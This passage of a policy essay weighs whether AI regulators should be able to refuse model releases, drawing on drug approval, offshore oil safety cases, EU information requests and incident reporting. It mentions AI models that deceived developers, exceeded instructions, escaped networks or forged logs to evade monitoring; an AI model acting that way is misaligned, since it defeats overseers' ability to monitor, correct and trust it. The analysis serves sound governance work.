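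Anthropic wants the state to have a role, but a weaker one than acceptance. Amodei's June essay uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its example and calls for the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the accompanying framework would have outside evaluators test models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and an agency could then block or withdraw a model.

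The bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October is narrower. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model, but only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other federal official could suspend one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. That bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International.

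Under the draft bill, the government couldn't stop M. It would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and the reviewer has shown only that the developer's evidence is worthless.

### Approval on the model of medicines

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, compares AI companies to drug laboratories. Chemists may work on dangerous compounds, but a company can't send a drug to pharmacies before it has undergone safety testing. The article would likewise restrict the public release of AI rather than research on it.

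A much more detailed plan, *Certified Safe* (2024), starts earlier and borrows mainly from aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set the conditions of release. The main advantage is that a developer can't build its case around the tests its model happens to pass.

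But the regulator has to know what to require. The unsolved problems that *Certified Safe* lists for its own scheme include compiling a complete set of requirements and finding reliable experiments for each. A drug company can count how many patients recover, but nobody has an equally direct measure of whether a model would deceive its developer, particularly if the model can recognise the test.

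The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its powers over drugs across several decades, mostly after disasters. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its safety. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required evidence that drugs work.

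The FDA does refuse drug applications, although often not permanently. In 2014, Leonard Sacks and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that the agency had approved half of 302 new drugs on the first application and nearly three quarters eventually. For drugs approved only after resubmission, the median delay was 435 days.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

The best-known switch to acceptance followed the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when gas leaked and ignited on a North Sea oil platform and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that government inspectors had visited the platform weeks before the explosion and missed serious faults in how the operator controlled maintenance. He recommended that every operator write a safety case and submit it to a regulator for acceptance. He also wanted to take safety regulation away from the energy ministry,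 which was promoting oil production at the same time. By the mid-1990s, no platform could operate in British waters without an accepted safety case.

No disaster on that scale has hit a British platform since, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. If such disasters had been happening about once every 20 years, the chance of none in the next 38 years, with no change in the rules, would be e^(−38/20), or about 15%. There is also no good comparison, because every operator came under the new rules at about the same time, while engineering was improving anyway.

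Australia has a similar system and publishes more figures. NOPSEMA (2026), the country's offshore safety regulator, received 849 safety cases between January 2017 and March 2026, 723 of them revisions. It doesn't publish how many it rejected, but in the same period it demanded a revised safety case 11 times and gave notice three times that it intended to withdraw an acceptance.

These numbers may be low because operators fix their safety cases knowing that NOPSEMA can refuse them, or because NOPSEMA is reluctant to use its powers. Knowing how many draft safety cases operators changed after NOPSEMA questioned them would help to settle which explanation is right, but the tables don't include that number.

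The accident figures point in different directions. This comparison uses two three-year periods in which people worked almost the same number of hours offshore.

| | 2017–2019 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 41.0 million | 41.7 million |
| Uncontrolled releases of 1 to 300 kg of hydrocarbons | 68 | 30 |
| Recordable injuries | 172 | 237 |
| Failures of controls critical to safety | 329 | 651 |

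The releases, which are the most relevant to a disaster like Piper Alpha, fell by more than half. The other two rose, perhaps because companies now report more. Reporting can also be incomplete. A manufacturing union spokesperson told Energy News Bulletin that some offshore incidents had never reached the regulator (*Unions slam NOPSEMA safety report*). Acceptance was compulsory throughout, so these changes don't show what difference compulsory acceptance makes.

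A power to refuse also does little if the regulator approves a bad plan. In 2009, a well in Australia's Montara field leaked oil into the Timor Sea for more than ten weeks. A public inquiry concluded that the Northern Territory's regulator should not have approved the drilling programme.

Offshore oil shows that a regulator can run an acceptance system for decades, with hundreds of filings, without shutting down the industry, but this example can't tell us how many accidents the system prevents.

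### Can regulators judge what they don't understand?

Developers know far more about their models than any official does. Amodei now favours regulation, but he concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that their rules can be both burdensome and useless.

Reviewing an argument takes less knowledge than building a model. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found its weakest claim using only public documents. *Certified Safe* adds that requiring approval narrows the gap in knowledge between regulators and developers, because a developer that wants permission has to hand over information.

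A company seeking approval may give the regulator the wrong information. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX without fully understanding software that could push the aircraft's nose down, partly because Boeing employees had misled it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. *Certified Safe* praises aircraft certification because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, but that figure excludes both 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad.

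Regulators will make mistakes, so the case for letting them refuse a release depends on how much harm those mistakes do. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and reviewers refuse 70% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. On average they would refuse 3.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so nearly three in four refusals would be wrong. The power is still worth having if stopping one dangerous release prevents more harm than delaying 2.7 safe ones causes (9.5 ÷ 3.5). That condition seems easy to meet if "dangerous" means able to help thousands of people attack hospitals, and much harder to meet if it means sometimes rude to users. A power to refuse should therefore cover only severe risks.

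### Does acceptance become a state seal?

If an accepted model later hurts somebody, the developer will argue in its defense that the government approved it. American courts have sometimes accepted that argument. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that burst, and the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the device blocked his claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label that the FDA had also approved. The rulings differ mainly because Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for devices but not for drugs.

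Legislators can therefore decide this in advance. An AI law could provide that acceptance is no defence in court, that the developer stays responsible, and that nobody may advertise a model as government-approved. Developers will object that they bear all the burden of regulation without any protection. Anthropic's draft bill would give them some by overriding certain state AI laws, including ones in force in California. The next month, Amodei opposed broad federal override of state laws, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

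Officials grow attached to their own decisions, and a legal clause won't prevent that. An authority has to admit a mistake to withdraw its acceptance of a safety case, which may be another reason NOPSEMA so rarely threatens to. It would help if acceptance expired after six months, because the authority could then ask for better evidence without saying its earlier decision was wrong.

Taking part in a government review can already serve as a weaker seal of approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model to the secret federal review and called the process "productive", CBS News reports. This may reassure customers, although they have no way of knowing what the reviewers found. If an authority published its reasons and the risks it hadn't examined, a company would be less able to use the review to deflect scrutiny.

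### Would developers become less candid?

A company that can lose a product launch over a bad test result has a reason to make its tests less demanding. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had problems. It might have hesitated to share this if METR had been able to block the model.

Under disclosure, however, a developer that leaves out an awkward result loses nothing unless somebody finds out. Omission is riskier under acceptance, because the authority can refuse a filing over a gap in the evidence. Whether a power to refuse makes filings more or less honest overall depends on whether the reviewer can spot such gaps. A reviewer can easily notice that a test for an obvious danger is missing, but not that the developer ran a test three times and reported only one of the runs. An authority with the power to refuse therefore also needs access to logs and penalties for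 concealment. Without them, the power would probably make filings less honest.

### How much would delay cost?

Reviews in other fields take much longer than the time between AI model releases. OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, less than a month after its predecessor came out.

| Review | Time |
|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review of AI models in the US | Up to 30 days |
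| Safety case in Australian waters | 90 days if new, 30 if revised, unless NOPSEMA explains why it needs longer |
| DeepMind's safety case, by outside reviewers | About three months |
| New drug at the FDA | Target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, usually after a 60-day initial check |

If the law delays a new model by 90 days, customers keep using the old one and lose 90 days of the improvement. That loss could be large for a model that finds new medicines but is small for one that writes slightly better emails. A patient with no existing treatment loses much more when the FDA takes a long time to review a drug. But the new model may be safer than the old one, in which case the delay keeps the less safe model on sale. A fast route for safety fixes would address this.

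Competition makes the delay more harmful. Customers can switch to a foreign rival that faces no such rule, and Amodei fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first if democratic ones stop. A rule that delays only releases lets a company keep training its next model, but it delays the revenue that pays for the training.

Review times can also fall. NOPSEMA cut its average review time for environment plans, which are separate from safety cases, from 115 days in 2013 to 68 in 2014, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Do not skimp on maintenance*. The time fell partly because companies sent better plans and partly because a rule change let the regulator ask for more information during an assessment.

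### Does an authority need the power to refuse to be taken seriously?

Developers sometimes stop without being told to. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was deceptive and exceeded its instructions. But the company says its September pause in training its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. A cautious company therefore stands to gain from a regulator that can refuse its competitors too.

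Without a purpose-built power to refuse, a government may use a law designed for something else. On 12 June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models, which CNA describes as the company's most advanced. The News International reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day. Export law exists to control what foreigners can obtain, and officials applying it needn't tell a developer which safety argument failed. A power to refuse on stated grounds, with a right of appeal, would give governments and developers more certainty.

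### Who would do the reviewing?

Suppose ten AI developers each file six safety cases a year. If each of the 60 reviews took four person-months, as the review of DeepMind's did, an authority would need 20 full-time reviewers. But about 85% of NOPSEMA's safety cases are revisions. If AI filings followed the same pattern and a revision took one person-month to review, the total would fall to 87 person-months a year, or about seven reviewers. That is probably too low, because a new AI model can differ from the last one far more than an offshore platform does after minor changes.

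The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding and industrial policy rather than model safety. New York's DIGIT has only begun to hire. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report at Oxford, has moved to California's emergency office, so it has at least one person who knows the subject well. AI companies recruit from the same small group. Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has gone to OpenAI.

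Funding the reviews is the easier part. New York's law lets DIGIT recover its costs from large developers, and Australia's offshore industry pays for NOPSEMA in the same way. Twenty reviewers at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year. If ten developers split this equally, each would pay $600,000, which is at most 0.12% of revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. The levy shouldn't depend on how many models the authority accepts, because that would give the authority a financial reason to accept more of them.

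An authority that can't hire enough people has to choose what happens when its reviews run late. Under strict acceptance, every model waits. An objection period, like the 60-day one the FDA used after 1938, instead lets the developer go ahead unless the authority names a specific defeater in time. If the authority names one, the developer must answer it before releasing the model. This would have caught the flaw in M's safety case without making the authority prove that M was dangerous. But an overloaded authority would let every model through, so an objection period suits one with enough staff to read each safety case at least once.

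### Before training, internal use or release

An authority should never refuse an incident report. It can decline to rely on an evaluation result, but it would do so as part of judging the argument that uses the result. Refusal therefore makes sense only for safety cases, and what a developer can reasonably put in one changes as the model develops.

Before training, nobody knows what a model will be able to do, so a developer can't show that the model will be harmless, but it can show that it will contain and monitor it. OpenAI wants the first of its proposed thresholds to depend on *monitorability*, meaning how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A regulator could ask for evidence of monitorability without trying to predict the model's abilities. It would also have to know that the training run was happening, which is why *Certified Safe* calls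 for better ways to track large amounts of computing power.

Observer's proposal would not cover companies' internal use of models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regulator that could refuse only public releases would have had no power to refuse its use. One objection is that companies use unfinished models internally every day, so reviewing each use would halt research. An authority could instead review a model when it first gets broad access to company systems, and again if the developer weakens the safeguards.

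At release, the developer has the most evidence, and the number of people who can misuse the model jumps. The harm a mistake can do depends on the form of release. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so an objection period may be enough. Once it has published the weights for anyone to download, neither the developer nor the authority can get them back, so publishing weights is the clearest case for making a developer wait until the authority has accepted its argument.

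## What should happen when a filing is incomplete?

Many filings arrive incomplete, even when the authority can refuse them. The authority's response should depend on why the information is missing. For example, it should give a developer more time if the developer doesn't yet know how its model escaped, but it may need to penalize one that knows and won't say.

| Why it is missing | Example | Response |
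|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't know yet | A report sent on the second day can't explain the cause of a break-in | Accept it and set a date for a follow-up report |
| The form doesn't ask | California's act doesn't require the incident form to ask which model was involved | Ask this developer now, and add the question to the form |
| Secrecy | The developer blacks out its description of a weak filter | Read the passage under confidential conditions |
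| Carelessness | Nobody attached the appendix with the test settings | Send a *deficiency letter*, which lists what is missing and sets a deadline |
| Withholding | The developer leaves out an outside tester's unwelcome report | Demand it formally, then seek a penalty |

An authority often can't tell whether a developer left something out carelessly or withheld it, because in both cases the filing may simply lack an appendix. It can make this easier by requiring developers to label every gap as "not yet known, expected by 14 May", "doesn't apply, because..." or "withheld, because...". The authority would send a deficiency letter for any gap without a label. A false label is more serious than a missing one, because somebody had to write it. If the European Commission had asked for the labels in a formal request, it could fine the developer for a false one.

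A useful deficiency letter also explains why each item matters. For the toy safety case, it might read: "Send the transcripts of all 200 attempts by 14 May. Without them we can't tell failures from refusals, and we will treat premise 3 as unsupported."

### Reporting in stages

A company should report an incident in stages, because it learns the facts gradually. The *initial* report, due within a day or so, covers what staff saw, which model was involved, who may be at risk and what the company has done so far. *Interim* reports correct those details and list what the company still doesn't know. The *final* report gives the cause and the repairs, or explains why the company couldn't find the cause. The EU code of practice and the EU's rules for banks both work this way. A bank has 24 hours after noticing a major computer incident to send its first notification, another 72 hours to send an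 intermediate report, and a month after that to send the final one.

An early report with gaps is better than a full report a month later because the most urgent decisions don't depend on knowing what caused the incident. An office can warn other victims and have logs preserved without knowing why a model misbehaved. Suppose a flaw lets a model into three more companies' networks every day until companies are warned about it. A partial report on day 2 instead of a full one on day 30 could spare 84 companies (28 × 3). Even if most early reports are false alarms, each takes up only a few hours of an official's time.

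Early accounts are often wrong. In July, for example, OpenAI gave a wrong explanation of its agents' motive. Developers should therefore report what they observed separately from what they think explains it. The authority shouldn't punish an honest mistake that the developer corrects promptly, or company lawyers will hold reports back until they are certain.

Regulators also need to receive the follow-up, but California doesn't require developers to amend their reports. The state's emergency office could reply to each report by asking for an update on a fixed date, even if nothing has changed, but the developer could ignore the request. Legislators could make amendments mandatory by replacing "may" with "shall" in one sentence of the act. New York's office may be able to require amendments through its rulemaking power.

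### Redactions

California's act lets developers black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It isn't clear that the emergency office could demand that text.

Fewer of these reasons apply to a filing that only officials will read. If one does apply, for example because a passage contains a customer's secrets or classified material, officials can read the passage on the developer's premises without taking a copy. But then they can't go back to the text when a new question comes up. To check later that nobody has changed the file, they can ask for its *cryptographic hash*, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even a comma.

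The EU has a stricter procedure for cases that may end in a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission set a deadline for a company to explain why each document or passage is confidential. The Commission may also require a clearly redacted version and a description of what each redaction covers, written without revealing the secret. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This gives companies little reason to mark every page confidential, and state offices would benefit from adopting the same rule.

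### The EU's first requests for information

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in dealings with the office, so he is well placed to know the date. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its new powers "this week", which is consistent with 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, three days after Euractiv's article. That date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published that weekend. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes the post.

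The requests covered four subjects:

- *Security:* how developers protect a model from theft, whether by people or by an AI.
- *Outside testing:* how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.
- *Monitoring:* how they watch what people do with a model after its release.
- *Copyright:* how they comply with EU copyright rules, including the duty to publish a summary of their training data.

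More than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Euractiv gives that number for the copyright questions alone, which went to companies that hadn't published the summary or hadn't answered informal questions, but the Commission's spokesman gave it for all the requests together. The number of companies that got the security questions isn't public. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission at first named no recipients, but by October the news agency AWP had named OpenAI and Anthropic in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

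The recipients had to answer, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because in some other areas of EU law a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, but not one made by formal decision. According to Mondaq, this distinction applies to the AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. But requests about general-purpose models come under Article 91 of the AI Act, which doesn't make the distinction. In the European Commission's published text, the provider "shall supply the information requested".

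Euractiv reports that a company would risk a fine only after ignoring two requests. Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* doesn't mention a second request in its list of finable conduct, so the second request may be the Commission's practice rather than a legal requirement. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman called the letters "simple requests" when explaining why it wouldn't name the recipients, so he probably meant that the Commission wasn't accusing anyone.

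The duty to answer presumably has the same limit here as in competition law. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and documents from a company but can't make it admit to breaking the law.

On 14 October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent its requests because it judged those documents insufficient. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* but notes that The Next Web hasn't verified it. The claim is plausible because both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, when an official said the Commission might need to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But gaps in these two companies' documents can't explain most of the August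 requests, which went to dozens of other companies and partly concerned copyright.

Virkkunen has since said something similar on the record. On 9 November she told Portuguese journalists that every company had replied to the August requests and that the office was analysing the answers. Three days earlier, the office had sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* lists them: how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

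The replies haven't yet led to any public finding. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, from unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies before the end of the year or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. (Bloomberg's sources date the questions about the incidents to October. Either there was an earlier round or they have the month wrong.)

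The companies could argue that the act doesn't cover events during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Commission official told Euronews the office won't enforce the act in the testing phase, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

Even if each incident report is complete, an authority can't tell from the reports how many incidents went unreported. One remedy is to have every developer send a quarterly list of all its incidents or, if it found none, a signed statement saying so and a description of how it searched. The description matters because, as Virkkunen pointed out, companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can't report incidents it doesn't know about, even under threat of a fine, but asking it to search its logs might uncover them, as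 Anthropic's search did in July.

### When the FDA won't start a review

The FDA can turn away a new drug application that is too incomplete to review. The procedure is called *refusal to file*:

1. The FDA has 60 days from receiving the application to decide whether it is complete enough.
2. If it isn't, the agency refuses to file it and gives the company its reasons in writing.
3. The company can fix the application and submit it again, or ask within 30 days for an informal meeting.
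4. After the meeting, the company can insist on a review of the application anyway. This is called filing *over protest*, and the FDA then has to review it.

PTC Therapeutics used the last option for ataluren, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA refused to file the application in 2016, and PTC filed it over protest. The agency then reviewed the application on its merits, and in October 2017 it declined to approve the drug and asked for another trial.

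A refusal to file is supposed to concern what is missing from an application, but it can easily become a judgment of the evidence. In February 2026 the FDA refused to file Moderna's application for a flu vaccine because it objected to the vaccine Moderna had used for comparison in its main trial. The application included that trial, so the FDA was criticizing the evidence. About a week after Moderna made the refusal public, the agency agreed to review a revised application.

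An AI authority could use the same steps with shorter deadlines. Sixty days is too long when developers replace models every few months, but a reviewer with a checklist could probably finish a completeness check in a week. A filer's right to insist on a review matters most because it stops the authority from avoiding a hard decision by calling a filing incomplete.

### Oklo's reactor

In March 2020 the start-up Oklo applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to build and run Aurora, a new type of small reactor, in Idaho. The NRC accepted the application for review that June. Its staff then asked for more information, particularly about the worst accident Aurora could plausibly have and which of its parts were important for safety. Under its rules, the NRC can deny an application if the applicant doesn't answer such a request within 30 days or another period set in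 the request.

On 6 January 2022, after 22 months, the NRC denied the application because Oklo still hadn't supplied enough information on these points. The NRC hadn't found the reactor unsafe, and its denial was "without prejudice", which meant Oklo could apply again. That September, Oklo sent the NRC a plan for discussions before a new application. In July 2025, NRC staff finished checking a draft of the new application's first part and found no significant gaps.

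A completeness check shows only whether an application has a chapter on accidents. Somebody has to study the chapter to find out that it doesn't establish what the worst accident would be. So the NRC wasn't necessarily wrong to accept Oklo's application for review, though the FDA might have turned it away at the start. Safety cases for AI will often have gaps that only close study reveals, as DeepMind's did.

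Checking a draft would also help AI developers, since a reviewer could tell them within days that a term such as "severe harm" is undefined. The authority should tell developers that a draft with no obvious gaps may still fail the full review.

### Stopping the clock

Where the law sets a deadline for an authority's decision, *stopping the clock* means not counting the days spent waiting for the developer. This is fair if the developer can't release its model until the authority decides. The developer then has a reason to answer quickly, and the authority doesn't lose review time because the developer left something out.

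If the model is already on sale, the developer earns money while the review is on hold, so it gains by answering slowly. The authority should set a deadline for the missing material, keep reviewing the rest of the filing, and decide when the deadline arrives. An objection period should start only when the filing is complete, or a developer could hold back the transcripts until the last day.

The authority should proceed with what it has in three situations:

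- *People are in danger now.* The Commission can order urgent interim measures against a model on a prima facie finding of a breach, including keeping the model off the market.
- *Nobody can supply the fact in time.* The cause of an incident may take months to find, and sometimes nobody ever finds it.
- *No answer would change the decision.* If M's test network looks nothing like a real company's, the missing transcripts can't rescue the argument. The authority should reject it for that reason instead of asking for them.

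Deciding early is less risky if the authority can correct its mistakes. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information when it closed it. Companies must get at least 21 days to submit observations on the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission doesn't have to consider observations that arrive late. A company can request an extension before the deadline, but must give reasons.

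### When missing evidence counts against the developer

In a safety case, the authority rarely needs to presume anything about missing evidence, because a premise without evidence simply remains unproven. A presumption matters when the authority has to prove something itself, such as a breach of the law. It should then presume that the missing evidence is unfavourable only if all of these are true:

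1. It asked for that specific evidence and set a reasonable deadline.
2. The developer has the evidence or could easily get it.
3. The authority offered a secure way to inspect it.
4. It warned the developer what it would presume.

The authority should presume no more than the missing evidence would have shown. If M's developer refuses to hand over the 200 transcripts, the authority may presume that most of the failures were refusals, but not that M can take over a network.

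Trade law has a similar rule. If an exporter accused of *dumping* (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) withholds its figures, investigators may use the best facts available, and the result may be worse for the exporter than if it had cooperated. American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. A judge may tell a jury to presume that a lost file was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to keep it from the other side. OpenAI wiped its agents' first message board while repairing a server, so an authority applying that test would need evidence that the company meant to withhold the messages before presuming they were unfavourable.

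The AI Act's articles on information requests and fines for model providers contain no explicit rule on presumptions. A Commission decision that relied on a presumption would have to survive review by the EU's courts, so the safer course is to fine the company for the incomplete answer and test the model.

### Can requests become a refusal?

An authority that can't refuse a model, or doesn't want to defend a refusal, can delay it by repeatedly asking questions. If each round takes 30 days and the review clock stops each time, three rounds delay the model by 90 days, which may be half of its commercial life. The authority never has to identify a defeater, and without a decision the developer may have nothing to appeal. Officials may do this without bad intentions, since nobody blames them for asking one more question.

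The risk is greatest where a model has to wait for acceptance. In the EU, the model stays on sale while the Commission asks questions. But the Commission normally has five years to fine a company for a breach, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. A company can therefore still be fined long after it has withdrawn the model.

Some limits would help:

- The authority sends one consolidated list of questions by a fixed date. It can add questions later only if an answer or a new event raises them.
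- Each question names the premise or legal duty it concerns.
- The clock can stop for no more than a set total, such as 45 days.
- The developer can demand a decision on the filing as it stands, with reasons, as drug companies can.

A cap on the total might tempt a developer to send vague answers until the authority runs out of time. The right to demand a decision also addresses this, because the authority could decide against the developer after the 45 days. The NRC did much the same with Oklo, and in giving its reasons it explained which gaps the company should fill.

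## How should a strategically framed filing be read?

A developer can answer every question an authority asks and still mislead it. *Strategic framing* means choosing, ordering or wording true statements so that the reader draws a more favourable conclusion than the full evidence supports. A deficiency letter can fix an accidental omission, but it won't help with strategic framing, because nothing in the filing looks missing. The reviewer has to ask what else the developer knew when it wrote each reassuring sentence.

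### How true statements mislead

The simplest way to frame a filing strategically is to run a test several times and report only the best result. If a model passes a sabotage test once in ten runs, the developer can truthfully write "the model has passed our sabotage test", and a reader who doesn't know about the other nine runs will take it as good news. The developer can get much the same effect by running ten different tests, or one test on ten versions of the model.

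When a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer can redefine the threshold instead of adding safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies. xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during the study, weakening some commitments without a clear justification. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. By August, it had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement.

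Such a change can be sensible, and a company may do more in practice than it promises in public. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, it explained its reasons at length. But often a developer doesn't need to change the text. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check, so a developer can decide that a danger isn't "severe".

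A company can also describe an incident so that it falls outside the legal definition. Suppose a model leaves a test network and forges its logs to hide this from the developer's monitoring software. An engineer might report it in those words, while a company lawyer might prefer "during a capability evaluation, an agent used an undocumented network path, and some log entries were inaccurate". Both versions are true, but the lawyer's sounds like a bug and omits the deception to subvert monitoring, which California may require the company to report. Since the developer decides whether to file, the authority may never see either version.

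A developer can also bury a finding instead of leaving it out. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the American law professor Wendy Wagner, describes this problem in US rulemaking. Agencies have to consider what companies send them when they write rules, and almost nothing limits how much companies can send. Companies can send so much technical detail that officials lose control of their agenda and poorer groups can't keep up. An AI developer could put a failed test on page 412 of a 600-page filing. A reviewer who reads only a sample of the pages will probably miss it, and the developer can later say that it disclosed everything.

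Finally, a statement can mislead because the developer leaves out relevant context. In the toy safety case, "M failed all 200 attempts" is true even if M refused to try in most of them.

### What one pass is worth

The damage from selective reporting is easy to calculate. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model passes a certain test 30% of the time, and a safe one passes 90% of the time. The developer names the test in advance, runs it once and reports a pass. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to:

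(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 7.7%

Now suppose the developer can run the test ten times and show only the best run. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model has a 97% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and a safe one almost certainly will, so the reviewer can learn almost nothing from a pass about whether the model is dangerous.

| Runs from which the developer picks the best | Chance that the model is dangerous, after a reported pass |
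|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 11.4% |
| 3 | 14.1% |
| 5 | 17.2% |
| 10 | 19.5% |

The test loses most of its value by the third run. It loses less if the runs aren't independent. If a model does the same thing every time, picking the best run doesn't change the result.

The ten runs would have been informative if the developer had reported them all. Three passes out of ten, for example, would make it more than 99.9% likely that the model was dangerous, because a safe model rarely passes so few.

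The reviewer often doesn't know how many times the developer ran the test. If a single run and the best of ten seem equally likely, a reported pass leaves the estimated risk at about 14%. A developer that ran the test only once would gain by proving it, because the estimate would fall to 7.7%. So if a filing doesn't give the number of runs, the reviewer should suspect that there were several.

### Why silence should count as bad news

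The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the general form of this argument in 1981. Grossman wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods, and Milgrom wrote about what a buyer should infer from a salesman's silence.

Suppose four developers each have a model, and the models have a 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% chance of being dangerous. Each developer knows its own figure and can either prove it or keep quiet. The authority knows the four figures but not which developer has which.

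1. If all four keep quiet, the authority assumes the average, 25%, for each of them.
2. The developers at 10% and 20% can do better than that, so they prove their figures.
3. The average of the remaining two is 35%. The developer at 30% can do better than that, so it speaks up too.
4. Only the developer at 40% is still silent, and the authority can work out why.

Nobody had to order the developers to disclose anything. But the argument depends on several conditions, and they often fail for AI.

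Silence is strong evidence of bad news only if the authority knows that the developer has the information. Suppose there is a perfect test for the danger in the earlier example, where the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the authority knows that the developer ran the test, silence means that the model failed. If there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran it, the developer could also be silent because its model is safe but untested, and the chance of danger rises only to 33% (0.2 ÷ 0.6). A developer that expects bad news therefore has a reason not to run the test. The authority also has to know that the test exists, which it may not if the danger is new.

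Treating silence as a sign of a bad result works only if developers can disclose their results without much harm and the authority can check them. A developer might have an excellent result that it can't prove without revealing a trade secret or a method of attack. If it keeps quiet for that reason, a suspicious authority will judge it too harshly.

The reader has to be suspicious enough of what a filing leaves out. In a laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin found that people who received no information assumed the worst much less often than they should have, and that the people withholding it profited (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021).

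The developer also has to care what the authority concludes. An emergency-management office can draw the right inference from a developer's silence, but if it can't refuse the model, the developer may lose nothing. This seems to be the biggest problem with relying on voluntary disclosure in the American states.

### What Boeing didn't tell the regulator

Boeing's dealings with the FAA over the 737 MAX are unusually well documented because the company admitted the facts in its January 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the US Department of Justice.

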